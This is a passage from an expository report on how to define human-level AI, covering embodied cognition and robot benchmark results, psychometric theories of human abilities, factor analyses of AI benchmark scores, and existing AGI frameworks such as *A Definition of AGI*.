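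Some critics of AI make the stronger claim that abstract thought itself depends on having a body, a view called *embodied cognition*. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that people handle most situations with skills they cannot turn into rules. For example, people can sit on a kitchen chair, a swivel chair or a deckchair without being able to list all the facts about chairs and bodies that this involves. Dreyfus thought that a computer without a body's needs and habits would never know which facts mattered in a given situation. In 1991, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued from evolution, as Moravec had. Animals that could see and move well took billions of years to evolve, and human reasoning followed quickly, so Brooks inferred that reasoning would be fairly simple to add once a machine could cope with the physical world.

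Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, stresses what children learn by watching the world. In 2024 he estimated how much data reaches a child's brain through the eyes in the first four years, assuming 16,000 waking hours and two million nerve fibres that each carry ten bytes a second:

$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2{,}000{,}000 \times 10 \approx 10^{15} \text{ bytes}.$$

This was about 50 times as much as the text used to train the largest language models of the time. LeCun concluded that text alone would not produce human-level AI. The comparison is hard to interpret because most of what we see repeats what we saw a moment earlier. Children born blind learn to reason without any of this visual data, though they can learn about objects by touch.

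### How well robots did in 2026

By 2026, laundry was one of the tasks that robots did best. DeGeurin's *Robots are finally folding towels* (2026) describes a robot from the French company Gobano Robotics that worked an 18-hour shift in an industrial laundry. News Anyway's *Sunday Robotics Home Robot Folds Clothes in Unfamiliar Houses with 99.1% Success* (2026) covers Memo, a wheeled robot that folded clothes in homes it had never entered.

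Other tests cover more kinds of task. The BEHAVIOR Challenge is a competition with 100 simulated household activities, from turning on a radio to cooking a meal. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that came second. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) includes tests of a real robot on 12 tabletop tasks, such as putting things away and preparing food. The robot in *Perceptive Humanoid Motion from Simulation* (2026) had to walk to objects, sit down, crawl under obstacles and push boxes. All these systems learned from movement data. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), researchers instead connected OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra to eight real robot set-ups without training it for any of them.

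| Task | Success | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Folding towels for 18 hours | 99.5% | DeGeurin |
| Folding clothes in unfamiliar homes | 99.1% | News Anyway |
| Walking, sitting, crawling and pushing in unfamiliar real places | 91% | *Perceptive Humanoid Motion from Simulation* |
| 12 real tabletop tasks | 57.9% | *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* |
| 100 simulated household tasks | 41.2% | He and colleagues |
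| GPT-6 Astra: picking up and placing rigid objects | 17 of 18 | *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* |
| GPT-6 Astra: folding cloth | 2 of 4 | the same |
| GPT-6 Astra: navigation and search | 9 of 23 | the same |
| GPT-6 Astra: inserting a plug | 0 of 11 | the same |

The towel robot had 68% of a human worker's output per hour, though it can work without breaks or sleep. The BEHAVIOR Challenge compares systems with people who steered the same simulated robot. Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026) explain in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* that these operators recorded 200 demonstrations of every task, and that a competing system has one and a half times their average time to finish. The operators used the same arms, so weak or clumsy arms cannot explain why the second-placed system failed more than half the time. However, the operators may have had a better view, since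 people who steer robots usually don't rely on the robot's own cameras.

Scores in this competition are rising quickly. Larchenko's team won in 2025 with an average score of 0.260 on 50 tasks, where completing a task earns 1 and partial success earns a fraction. In 2026 the team scored 0.371 on the same tasks, with less time allowed, but came ninth.

GPT-6 Astra's failures involved all three parts of physical ability. The body was at fault when one robot's torso overheated, which ended both of its attempts to collect flowers. Inserting a plug requires fine control. In a simulated flat, the sink overflowed while the model kept pushing a tap handle that it needed to turn, which suggests it did not know how the tap worked. It also left a refrigerator open for almost eight minutes while it carried fruit to a table.

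The model was also slow. It correctly decided to turn off the burner under an egg, but took so long that the egg charred. When it ran a real humanoid robot, it spent about 90% of the time reasoning. Many simulators pause during a model's reasoning, so their scores don't reflect this weakness.

In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026) designed a test to isolate control. The instructions are easy to understand, but the robot must turn and align objects precisely. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in only 11.1% of attempts. In other experiments, it used signals from touch sensors to correct its movements, so it could make some use of a sense it had never had.

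The distinction between body and control applies to the senses as well. One of the robots running GPT-6 Astra had to put a flower in a vase, but the camera on the arm holding the flower could not see the vase's opening. The model moved the robot's other arm until its camera had a clear view, and then put the flower in. Knowing where to point the cameras is a skill, even though the cameras themselves are part of the body. Researchers are also starting to measure how robots use touch. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey, describes new benchmarks that assess how a robot hand makes contact with objects as well as how it moves.

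Robots can now do several parts of the coffee test. The robot in *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* makes pour-over coffee in about four minutes. When it failed at two steps with the filter, retries succeeded only 14% and 8% of the time. Adding a program that took account of the robot's recent movements raised these rates to 94% and 82% without any change to its body. Berliner Zeitung's *Dieser KI-Roboter räumt eine fremde Küche auf* describes a humanoid robot, run by GPT-6 Astra, that explored a laboratory kitchen it had never seen, gathered up bags of coffee and threw away spoiled milk. Neither robot attempted the whole test, from the front door to the served cup. According to News Anyway, Sunday Robotics does not yet consider its robot Memo reliable at making coffee.

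### Reasoning without a body

Evidence from people cannot settle whether abstract thought needs a body, because everyone has one. Dreyfus discussed Madeleine, a woman the neurologist Oliver Sacks had described. She was blind from birth, had cerebral palsy and had barely used her hands by the age of 60. But she was eloquent and well informed, and had learned much of what she knew from books others read to her. Opponents of Dreyfus took her as proof that knowledge does not depend on an active body. Dreyfus replied that she still had feelings and a body that could move through the world with other people's help. The sociologist Harry Collins objected that if so little was enough, having a body was not a very demanding condition.

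Language models are a better test because they have no body. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored 35 out of 42 points on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, and later models have worked on research mathematics. These results are strong evidence that a system can reason abstractly without a body of its own. They also contradict Brooks's expectation that machines would have to master the physical world first.

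A defender of embodied cognition can reply that the models learned from text written by people with bodies, and that perhaps nobody could have invented geometry without having moved through space. Even if that is true, a machine could still learn those ideas from text. LeCun's view is harder to dismiss if it is only about physical understanding. Sunday Robotics trained Memo on data from human hands, and GPT-6 Astra struggled with taps and plugs when it had no demonstrations to learn from.

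The evidence supports treating physical competence as a separate human capacity, since a model can reason very well and still be unable to insert a plug, and a robot can fold towels without being able to prove a theorem. But physical competence and reasoning are not completely independent. On 14 BEHAVIOR tasks, Larchenko and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra scored 0.639, compared with 0.108 for their model trained to control robots. They had picked these tasks because GPT-6 Astra did better on them in earlier trials, so the gap overstates its general advantage. The result still shows that a general model can sometimes make up for its lack of robot training.

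An employer hiring a cleaner cares about the body as well, because a robot with weak arms cannot move a wardrobe. A standard that compares minds can leave out strength and sensor quality but still count control and physical knowledge. The fairest way to measure control and physical knowledge is to have the AI operate a robot that people can already operate well, give the AI and the human operators the same camera images, and count the time the AI spends thinking.

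## Does psychology have an agreed list of human abilities?

Psychologists have tested people's abilities for more than a century, and many use the same list of about ten broad abilities. They disagree about how many of these are separate and what else belongs on the list. Most such lists come from *factor analysis*, a statistical method that groups tests whose scores tend to rise and fall together across people.

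### From test scores to a list of abilities

Suppose a thousand adults take two verbal tests, vocabulary and reading comprehension, and two spatial tests, in which they imagine unfolding a piece of paper or rotating an object. A researcher first calculates the correlation between each pair of tests. A correlation of 1 means that scores on one test perfectly predict scores on the other, and 0 means that they do not predict them at all. The table gives invented figures. Its last two rows are for two dexterity tests that the same people take later, placing pegs in holes and threading beads.

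| | Vocabulary | Reading | Unfolding | Rotation | Pegs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 0.7 | | | | |
| Unfolding | 0.3 | 0.3 | | | |
| Rotation | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | | |
| Pegs | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | |
| Threading | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The researcher then checks whether a single underlying ability, or *factor*, could explain the first four tests. Each test would depend on the factor to some degree, which psychologists call its *loading* ($\lambda$), and the correlation between any two tests would be the product of their loadings:

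$$r_{ij} = \lambda_i \lambda_j.$$

If one factor explained these correlations, the vocabulary–reading correlation times the unfolding–rotation correlation would equal the vocabulary–unfolding correlation times the reading–rotation correlation, because both would be the product of all four tests' loadings on that factor. But the first is $0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.49$ and the second is $0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.09$, so one factor is not enough.

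Two factors are enough. If the tests in each pair depend equally on their factor, every loading is $\sqrt{0.7} \approx 0.84$. The two factors must also correlate with each other at $0.3 / 0.7 \approx 0.43$ to produce the correlation of 0.3 between verbal and spatial tests. The researcher names the factors "verbal ability" and "spatial ability" after the tests in each pair. Many psychologists explain the correlation between such factors by a *general ability*, or *g*, that affects both.

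A different description reproduces every correlation just as exactly. In it, all four tests have a loading of 0.71 on a general ability. A second factor has loadings of 0.45 on the verbal tests and −0.45 on the spatial ones, so it represents a leaning towards words rather than shapes. We therefore cannot tell from the mathematics whether people have two abilities or one ability and a leaning.

Real data are less tidy, and researchers need a rule for how many factors to keep. A common rule, named after Henry Kaiser, keeps any factor that accounts for more of the variation in scores than a single test does. *Parallel analysis* is usually stricter. It keeps only factors stronger than those a computer finds in random numbers.

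When the researcher adds the two dexterity tests, a third group appears, because these tests correlate strongly with each other and hardly at all with the rest. The people were just as dexterous before the tests were added. Kyllonen's *Taxonomy of cognitive abilities and measures for assessing artificial intelligence* quotes the psychologist Wendy Johnson's remark that "factor analysis spits back at us only what we put into it". A researcher who added two measures of how fast people digest a meal would probably get a digestion factor too. Factor analysis can show which tests belong together, but someone has to decide beforehand which tests measure mental abilities.

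### Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

In 1904, Charles Spearman noticed that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, and proposed that a general ability explained this. Louis Thurstone gave students a wider range of tests in the 1930s and found seven separate abilities, including word fluency, memory and spatial visualisation. Later researchers showed that both could be right, since separate abilities can still correlate with each other. Raymond Cattell and John Horn distinguished *fluid* ability, which people use on unfamiliar problems, from *crystallised* ability, which draws on what they have learned. In 1993, John Carroll published a reanalysis of about 460 sets of test results that other researchers had collected over most of a century.

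Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory combines this work into a hierarchy with three levels. The bottom level has about 80 narrow abilities, such as inductive reasoning, and the middle level has about ten broad abilities. The top level is usually general ability, and Kyllonen writes that it accounts for 30–70% of the variation between people in any test score. The table lists the usual broad abilities, with a typical test for each.

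| Broad ability | Typical test |
|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning | Work out which piece is missing from a pattern |
| Comprehension and knowledge | Explain what a word means |
| Quantitative knowledge | Solve an arithmetic problem |
| Reading and writing | Spell words or understand a passage |
| Short-term memory | Repeat a string of digits |
| Long-term storage and retrieval | List words that begin with S and end with N |
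| Visual processing | Imagine cutting up a painted block and count the painted faces |
| Auditory processing | Tell similar sounds apart |
| Processing speed | Match simple pictures against the clock |
| Decision and reaction speed | Press a button as soon as a light comes on |

Psychologists have proposed adding touch, smell, the sense of one's own movement, psychomotor skill (such as coordinating several limbs) and emotional intelligence. Carroll left out smell, touch and psychomotor skill because he did not consider them cognitive abilities. He made that choice before doing any calculations, so his results are not evidence that a list of human abilities should exclude them.

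CHC theory has greatly influenced intelligence tests, but in 2019 a special issue of *Applied Measurement in Education* published several critiques. One complaint, in Kyllonen's summary, is that the theory includes too many abilities with too little evidence for each, and that more of the evidence should come from tests other than the commercial Woodcock-Johnson battery, which is closely tied to the theory. Gary Canivez and Eric Youngstrom were among the critics who thought the theory gives too little weight to general ability (*g*). If a child's scores for memory and visual processing mostly reflect *g*, a school psychologist learns little by looking at them separately. John Wasserman thought the list might rank some abilities wrongly. Carroll had put quantitative reasoning under fluid reasoning, but mathematical prodigies suggest that ability with numbers may deserve a higher place.

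The theory's founders didn't agree either. Horn denied that general ability existed, while Carroll thought the evidence for it was overwhelming. Carroll also questioned whether the combined theory that carries his name was needed or supported by the evidence.

Johnson and Thomas Bouchard proposed a rival hierarchy with only three main abilities under *g*: verbal ability, perceptual ability and the ability to rotate images mentally. It has fitted some sets of test scores better than CHC theory has. But Johnson wrote that, like Carroll, she and Bouchard had not found the mind's natural divisions.

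These disputes matter less to someone who only needs a checklist, because all the theories include many of the same abilities. A checklist can include arithmetic, for example, whether it is classed as a broad ability or as part of reasoning. It is harder to decide what to leave out. Kyllonen, who was advising the OECD on how to test AI for its effects on work, thought that speed, hearing and psychomotor skill were less relevant to machines. He also suggested leaving out the ability to memorise arbitrary material, since people now have technology for that. *A Definition of AGI*, by contrast, bases its score on CHC theory and includes memory. Both lists draw on the same research, but they differ because they serve different purposes.

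### Abilities that nearly everyone has

A more basic problem is that factor analysis depends on differences between people. The correlation between two tests is

$$r_{XY} = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(X,Y)}{s_X s_Y},$$

where the numerator measures how far the two sets of scores vary together, and $s_X$ and $s_Y$ measure how widely each set is spread. If everyone gets the same score on a test, its spread is zero and the correlation does not exist. If nearly everyone gets full marks, the few mistakes may come from tiredness or a misread question, and the test will correlate weakly with everything else. People who design intelligence tests usually drop such questions because they do not help to rank anyone.

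All healthy adults can recognise their mother and know that a cup still exists when it is under a cloth. These capacities are important, but they barely appear in a list of abilities based on differences between healthy adults. A machine could lack them and still score well on everything in the list.

*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of tests that almost every person passes but that can still separate one model from another. The study gave 54 language models written versions of 13 tasks from psychology and compared the results with published human data. On stories about a person who has a false belief about where something is, for example because someone moved it while they were away, people answered correctly 98% of the time and models 77%. When asked to repeat three digits backwards, people were right 96% of the time and models 61%, although the models could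 still see the digits. The study tested only models that anyone can download, and the strongest AI systems would probably do better.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found the same contrast in a search for tokens hidden in boxes. Players should avoid reopening boxes they know to be empty. Eleven people scored 0.98 out of 1 on average when they had a record of their earlier moves. Ten models with the same record had scores ranging from 0 to 1 when they had to read the boxes from a picture.

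A similar problem affects experiments that work on almost everyone. In the Stroop task, people see a word such as "red" in blue ink and must name the ink's colour. Nearly everyone finds this harder than when the word and the ink match. Craig Hedge and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that such consistent effects are often poor for ranking people, because people differ so little. Hou and colleagues found that a conflict between word and colour lowered people's accuracy from 98% to 93%, but models' from 93% to 56%.

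Psychologists can also find capacities that adults share by studying when children acquire them or what people lose after brain damage. Some patients can no longer recognise faces but can still recognise objects, which suggests that recognising faces is partly a separate capacity, though healthy adults seldom notice they have it. Lists for comparing machines with people need this kind of evidence as well as factor analysis.

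### What people can do and what they tend to do

Psychologists separate *abilities* from *traits* by how they measure them. An ability test has right or better answers and measures the best someone can do, so the tester encourages people to try hard. A trait questionnaire has no right answers and measures what someone usually does, such as how often they start conversations with strangers. A quiet person may be perfectly able to start one. Psychologists call such traits "non-cognitive", although the behavior they describe also involves thinking.

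The separation is not perfect, because people who don't try get lower scores on ability tests. Timothy Bates and Gilles Gignac reported in 2022 that paying adults for better results raised their scores by about 2.5 IQ points on average, whereas an earlier review had put the effect at almost 10. If the smaller figure is right, intelligence tests mostly measure ability, at least in healthy adult volunteers.

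It is sometimes hard to distinguish what a language model can do from what it tends to do. Hou and colleagues asked models to answer general knowledge questions and rate their confidence. They measured how often a correct answer received a higher rating than a wrong one, where 50% is chance. The figure was 71% for people and 57% for models. But a model assigns a probability to each possible answer before it chooses one. In the 41 models where the researchers could measure these probabilities well enough, the probabilities separated right from wrong answers 76% of the time. Those models had information about when they were likely to be wrong, but did not use it well when asked to rate their confidence.

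A tester who looked only at the ratings would conclude that these models cannot judge their own answers, but the probabilities suggest that they can and usually don't. A standard that compares abilities should count the probabilities, because it concerns the best a system can do. Someone who relies on the model's stated confidence, such as a patient asking about a drug, cares more about what it usually does.

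### Gardner's multiple intelligences

The psychologist Howard Gardner rejected factor analysis as the main way to find abilities. In *Frames of Mind* (1983), he proposed seven separate intelligences: linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily-kinaesthetic, interpersonal (understanding others) and intrapersonal (understanding oneself). He later added an eighth, for recognising plants, animals and other things in nature. He used eight criteria to decide what counted:

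- brain damage can destroy or spare it separately from other abilities;
- some people, such as prodigies, are exceptional at it;
- it has identifiable core operations, such as telling musical notes apart;
- it develops in a recognisable way from beginner to expert;
- it has a plausible evolutionary history;
- experiments support its separateness;
- test scores support its separateness;
- people can express it in symbols, such as words, numbers or musical notation.

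Gardner did not require a candidate intelligence to meet every criterion, and he admitted that choosing intelligences this way was closer to artistic judgement than scientific assessment. Someone else could apply the same criteria and get a different list.

The main evidence against Gardner's theory contradicts his claim that the intelligences are largely independent. In 2006, Beth Visser, Michael Ashton and Philip Vernon gave 200 adults two tests for each of his eight intelligences. Scores on the linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, naturalistic and interpersonal tests depended substantially on general ability. Scores on the musical, bodily and self-understanding tests depended on it less. Gardner replied that the tests did not measure the intelligences he had in mind, but neither he nor his supporters have produced a set of tests on which people's scores are independent.

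This evidence is a good reason not to treat the eight intelligences as separate systems in the mind, but a weaker reason to leave any of them off a list for machines. People who are good with words tend to be good with numbers, but a machine may be good at only one. Several of Gardner's criteria also have an advantage over factor analysis, because they do not depend on differences between healthy adults. Brain damage, for example, can show that a capacity is separate even if everyone else has it.

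Gardner's criteria may be too broad. Recognising faces meets several of them, and so might the sense of smell. He also counted the body skills of dancers and surgeons as an intelligence. Critics said "talent" would be a better word, but changing the word does not settle whether a human-level machine needs the skill.

### Emotional intelligence

Peter Salovey and John Mayer introduced emotional intelligence as a scientific idea in 1990. With their colleague David Caruso, they proposed three criteria in 1999 for deciding whether it, or anything else, was an intelligence:

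- it must consist of mental performance, such as solving problems, and not of preferred behaviour or self-esteem;
- it must consist of related abilities that correlate with established intelligences but are distinct from them;
- it must develop with age and experience.

By the first criterion, only some of what people call emotional intelligence qualifies. Many questionnaires ask people how well they usually handle their feelings, which measures a trait or their opinion of themselves rather than an ability. Kyllonen considers only performance tests relevant to AI. In one, a man who has always been good with gadgets can't get his new phone to work, and the test-taker chooses what he is most likely feeling from options such as surprise, confusion and frustration. Such tests need an agreed right answer, which is harder to justify for feelings than for arithmetic. To decide which answer is right,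 researchers have used the most common answer, experts' opinions or theories of emotion.

The evidence on the second criterion is fairly good. Mayer and his colleagues found that scores on their test correlated at about 0.36 with verbal intelligence. Bryan and Mayer (2020) combined 60 articles and found that broad abilities correlate at 0.52 to 0.66 on average, depending on the method. They suggest judging candidate intelligences against these figures. A much higher correlation would suggest that the candidate is an existing ability under a new name, while one near zero would suggest that it isn't an intelligence. By this standard, emotional intelligence is related to other abilities but quite distinct from them. The comparison is rough, because imperfect tests lower the correlation between any two abilities, and some methods correct for this.

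In 2014, Carolyn MacCann and colleagues gave people tests of emotional intelligence alongside CHC-type tests and found that emotional intelligence fit as another broad ability under *g*. Bryan and Mayer (2021) analysed 87 studies and found that abilities concerning people, including emotional intelligence, are distinct from abilities concerning things, such as spatial and quantitative ability. Mayer had a stake in this result, but the studies came from many researchers.

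There is therefore a good case for including emotional intelligence on the list, if it means recognising, understanding and managing emotions when a situation requires it. A machine does not need to feel anything to do this. Katja Schlegel and colleagues reported in 2025 that six language models averaged 81% on five tests of emotional intelligence, compared with 56% for people. The tests used written multiple-choice questions, so they did not show whether the models could comfort someone or notice a change in a friend's voice.

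Kyllonen also suggests adding collaboration. Anita Woolley and colleagues found in 2010 that some teams did better than others on a wide range of tasks. The difference had less to do with the members' individual ability than with how well they read each other's emotions. Later researchers have disputed the size of this effect. If it is real, some human abilities belong to groups, and comparing AI with individual people would miss them.

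### Creativity and motivation

Psychologists usually call an idea creative if it is both new and useful. They often measure creativity by how many ideas people can produce and how unusual those ideas are. In one test, people have a few minutes to list what would happen if nobody had to eat. This tests ability because some answers are better than others and people are trying to do well.

CHC theory puts this skill under long-term storage and retrieval, because people search their memories when they look for ideas. Some of its critics object that recalling a known fact is very different from inventing something. The statistical evidence gives some support to both sides. Creativity is more closely related to retrieval and visual ability than to most other broad abilities. But a 2021 review of 112 studies by Anne Gerwig and colleagues found that the ability to produce many ideas correlates with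 intelligence at only about 0.25. That is well below the usual correlation between broad abilities, so someone could do well on the rest of the list and still have few ideas.

Creativity involves more than producing ideas on request. A composer or inventor also has to look for problems that nobody has set, recognise which ideas are good, and keep working on them for years. Recognising good ideas is an ability, but looking for problems and carrying on without encouragement are mostly traits, and people with equal ability differ widely in them. It is therefore best to split up "creativity" and list only the production and judgement of ideas as abilities.

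Motivation is a trait and doesn't meet Mayer and Salovey's first criterion, because it concerns what people want and how hard they try. That is a sensible reason to leave it out of a comparison of abilities, but motivation can be harder to separate from ability in machines. If a person stops halfway through a long job, a tester can offer a reward to find out whether they were just bored. When a model stops halfway, the tester may not know whether it is unable to finish or has only learned to hand in work early. The tester can try different instructions, but may never find the ones that work best.

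One solution is to replace motivation with abilities that usually depend on it. A list can include finishing a week-long job, or returning to a goal after an interruption, without requiring boredom, ambition or pride. Similar reasoning supports testing whether a machine weighs risks well and ignoring whether it has bodily feelings. This solution still leaves out people's ability to choose their own goals. Whether a human-level machine should do that depends partly on what people want from machines, which cannot be determined by psychological tests.

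### Do AI models' scores form the same groups?

Researchers can also apply factor analysis to AI, using models' benchmark scores in place of people's scores on psychological tests. If the scores formed the same groups as human scores, a list of human abilities would be a natural way to describe machines. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), an early attempt, covered 29 models and 27 tasks and found three factors, two of which it interpreted as reasoning and comprehension. In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found a strong general factor in 591 models' scores on 12 tests. They preferred to call it "achievement" because the tests mostly measured acquired knowledge.

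Several larger or newer analyses followed. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) used a wide range of language tasks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) and *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) used a public leaderboard of open models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) used scores for models released between 2019 and 2025. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) included tests of paid professional work. The table also includes the factor analyses by Haznitrama and colleagues, who used standard benchmarks, and by Hou and colleagues, who used their psychological tasks.

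| Study | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Eight factors |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | One dominant factor |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | One factor, with 75% of the variation |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | One factor, with 90% of the variation |
| Hardy and colleagues | Over 4,000 | 6 | A general factor and one for each benchmark |
| Hou and colleagues | 54 | 13 | Two factors, the larger with 39% of the variation |
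| Zhu | 96 | 12 | One factor, with 79% of the variation |

On ordinary benchmarks, the largest factor often explains more of the variation in models' scores than in people's, where Krakauer puts it at 40–60%. This need not mean that models have more general intelligence. If a psychologist tested people aged 3 to 30 together, nearly all their scores would correlate strongly, because adults would do better than small children across the tests. Collections of models similarly mix small, old models that are bad at most things with large, new ones that are good at most things. Many of the models are also modified copies of the same few, so they are not independent subjects.

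Kearns argues that the general factor largely stands in for model size. Zhu tested the effect of release date by removing the part of each score that the date could predict. The largest factor's share of the variation the tests shared then fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the sample was too small to rule out chance as the cause. Krakauer found that on four benchmarks the largest factor's share fell from 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among later ones. That could mean models are becoming more specialised, but the last group contained only four models.

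The number of factors again depends on the tests and the rules for deciding how many to keep. Maimon and colleagues used 44 tasks and kept eight factors, based on Kaiser's rule and a target for how much variation to explain. They don't claim that eight is the one correct number. Zhu used 12 benchmarks and found only one factor by either Kaiser's rule or parallel analysis. But a model's scores on three factors predicted its results on the work-related benchmarks slightly better than an overall average did, so a single number misses some real differences between models.

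The groups of benchmarks often look unlike human abilities. Maimon and colleagues found arithmetic in the same group as writing faithful summaries, apparently because both require exactness, while two tests of answering questions were in different groups. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) mentions an analysis that found a second factor for being good at coding but bad at vision and mathematics, a pattern common in Anthropic's Claude models. CHC theory has no such ability, and the pattern probably reflects how one company trains its models. *Can the capability of Large Language Models be described by human ability?* (2025) also compared groups of benchmarks with a classification of human abilities, and concluded that abilities similar in people are not necessarily similar in models.

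In the most direct test, Hou and colleagues sorted their 13 tasks into five groups from psychology: working memory, cognitive control, episodic memory (memory for events), social reasoning and metacognition (judging one's own thinking). If these were separate abilities in models, a model's scores on the other tasks in a group should help predict its score on the remaining task. Using the groups reduced the prediction error by only 3%, which could easily be chance. They also tried all 600,600 ways of sorting the tasks into groups of the same sizes, and about one in seven did at least as well. Simulations suggested that if the groups were as strong in models' scores as they are in human scores, they would usually have done noticeably better than random groups.

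Their comparison with people who had taken several of the same tasks was less clear. Among 345 people, correlations were on average 0.16 higher within groups than between groups, while in models there was almost no difference. But the gap between people and models was uncertain, and in another sample the result depended on how the researchers scored one of the memory tests. The evidence therefore gives reason not to assume that models have the human groups, but it does not prove that they lack them.

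Factor analysis can't detect an ability on which all models score the same, just as it can't detect one on which all people do. Krakauer points out that a benchmark becomes useless for this purpose once all the leading models approach full marks. It is also useless if they all fail. For example, if no model could learn a new job over several months, every model would score zero on a test of that ability, and it would not appear among the factors.

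Psychologists can learn a lot about a person from a few tests, because human abilities correlate in familiar ways. For example, pattern puzzles are among the best tests of people's fluid reasoning, and scores on them are closely related to general ability. Haznitrama and colleagues found that models' scores on picture versions of these puzzles had almost no correlation (0.09) with their average on standard benchmarks. Models' combined scores on the three psychological tests in the study did correlate strongly with that average (0.86), but the study tested at most ten models. Until larger studies show which abilities go together in machines, testers who want to know whether a model has a particular human ability should test it directly.

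## Which capacities do current AGI frameworks include and leave out?

Several groups have drawn up lists of human abilities to test AI on. Nearly all include reasoning, memory, language and vision. They differ over movement, touch, speed, creativity and temperament, partly because they were designed for different uses.

### From 14 competencies to a rule about physical tasks

One of the broadest lists came from a 2009 workshop at the University of Tennessee, where researchers tried to plan a route to human-level AI. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) lists 14 areas of competence: perception, actuation (moving and using tools), memory, reasoning, attention, communication, social interaction, planning, learning, motivation, emotion, understanding of oneself and others, building and creating, and dealing with quantities.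 Perception includes smell, taste and touch as well as sight and hearing, and motivation includes altruism and the ability to delay gratification.

Adams and colleagues described their list of capacities as intuitive and thought that a precise one was beyond the science of the time. They made it broad because designers tend to test whatever their test environment makes easy, and a long list helps them notice what is missing. Testing a system through a chat window, for example, will never show that it cannot smell smoke. They did not expect every project to build every capacity on the list. Where vision or fine movement was still too difficult, they were willing to let a simplified program or even a human helper supply it, so that work on other abilities could continue.

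*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) reviewed nine earlier definitions and proposed six principles for a better one. One principle is that an AGI must be able to do cognitive tasks and metacognitive ones, such as noticing that a question is too hard and asking for help. Physical skill would make a system more general, but it is not required.

The paper gives little argument for this principle. It notes that most definitions already focus on cognitive tasks and that robotics lags behind other kinds of AI. But slow progress in robotics only means that a standard with physical tasks would take longer to meet. The paper also defines cognitive tasks as non-physical, which leaves it unclear how to classify tasks such as threading a needle that require both dexterity and close attention.

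The case for including metacognition is better, because nobody can prepare a system in advance for every use people will find for it. A general system therefore has to learn new skills and recognise when it lacks one. Morris and colleagues do not require consciousness or feelings, because they think a definition should concern what a system can do rather than how it does it.

Morris and colleagues also chose not to list every task, because they thought a complete list was impossible. They proposed a "living benchmark" that people would keep adding tasks to. A critic could show that a system was not an AGI by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. A few failures would not disqualify the system, since people fail at some tasks too, but Morris and colleagues didn't specify how many would.

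The reference group also changes with the task. A "competent" AGI must do at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and "skilled" means having the skill in question. Its English writing, for example, is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. If the tasks also include law and chemistry, hardly anyone will belong to every reference group, so even this level is well above what a typical person can do across all the tasks.

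### Ten domains of equal weight

In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and many colleagues published *A Definition of AGI*, which lists capacities specifically enough for people to score a system themselves. The list is adapted from CHC theory, a hierarchy of human abilities that many psychologists use and that one co-author, the psychologist Kevin McGrew, helped develop. *A Definition of AGI* defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in ten domains. Each domain counts for 10% of the total score, to reward breadth. The table gives an example from each domain and the scores of two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

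| Domain | Example of a test | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in probability | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities around fixed dates | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Answer questions about a film after watching it | 2% | 4% |
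| Long-term memory storage | Recall the topic of yesterday's conversation | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Find the path to the centre of a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in 60 seconds | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

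*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses rival definitions of AGI, gives one advantage of taking the domains from an older theory, which is that nobody can quietly drop a domain after a favourite system has failed it. But CHC theory does not determine how to adapt the tests to machines or how much each should count.

Hendrycks and his colleagues split long-term memory into storage and retrieval, as some recent versions of CHC theory do, and merged two kinds of speed into one domain. Long-term memory therefore counts for 20% of the total, and GPT-5 earned only 4 of those 20 points. The weights within domains are more surprising, since planning is worth one point while the quality of a system's synthetic voice, including whether it sounds robotic or keeps interrupting people, is worth three. The researchers acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable.

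Other researchers have taken quite different lists from the same theory. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) measures generality with a few CHC abilities and adds a domain for sensing and movement, citing evidence that the body is central to human thought. It measures memory and speed separately, as part of performance. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) uses a similar scheme, with two groups of domains that each count for half the score.

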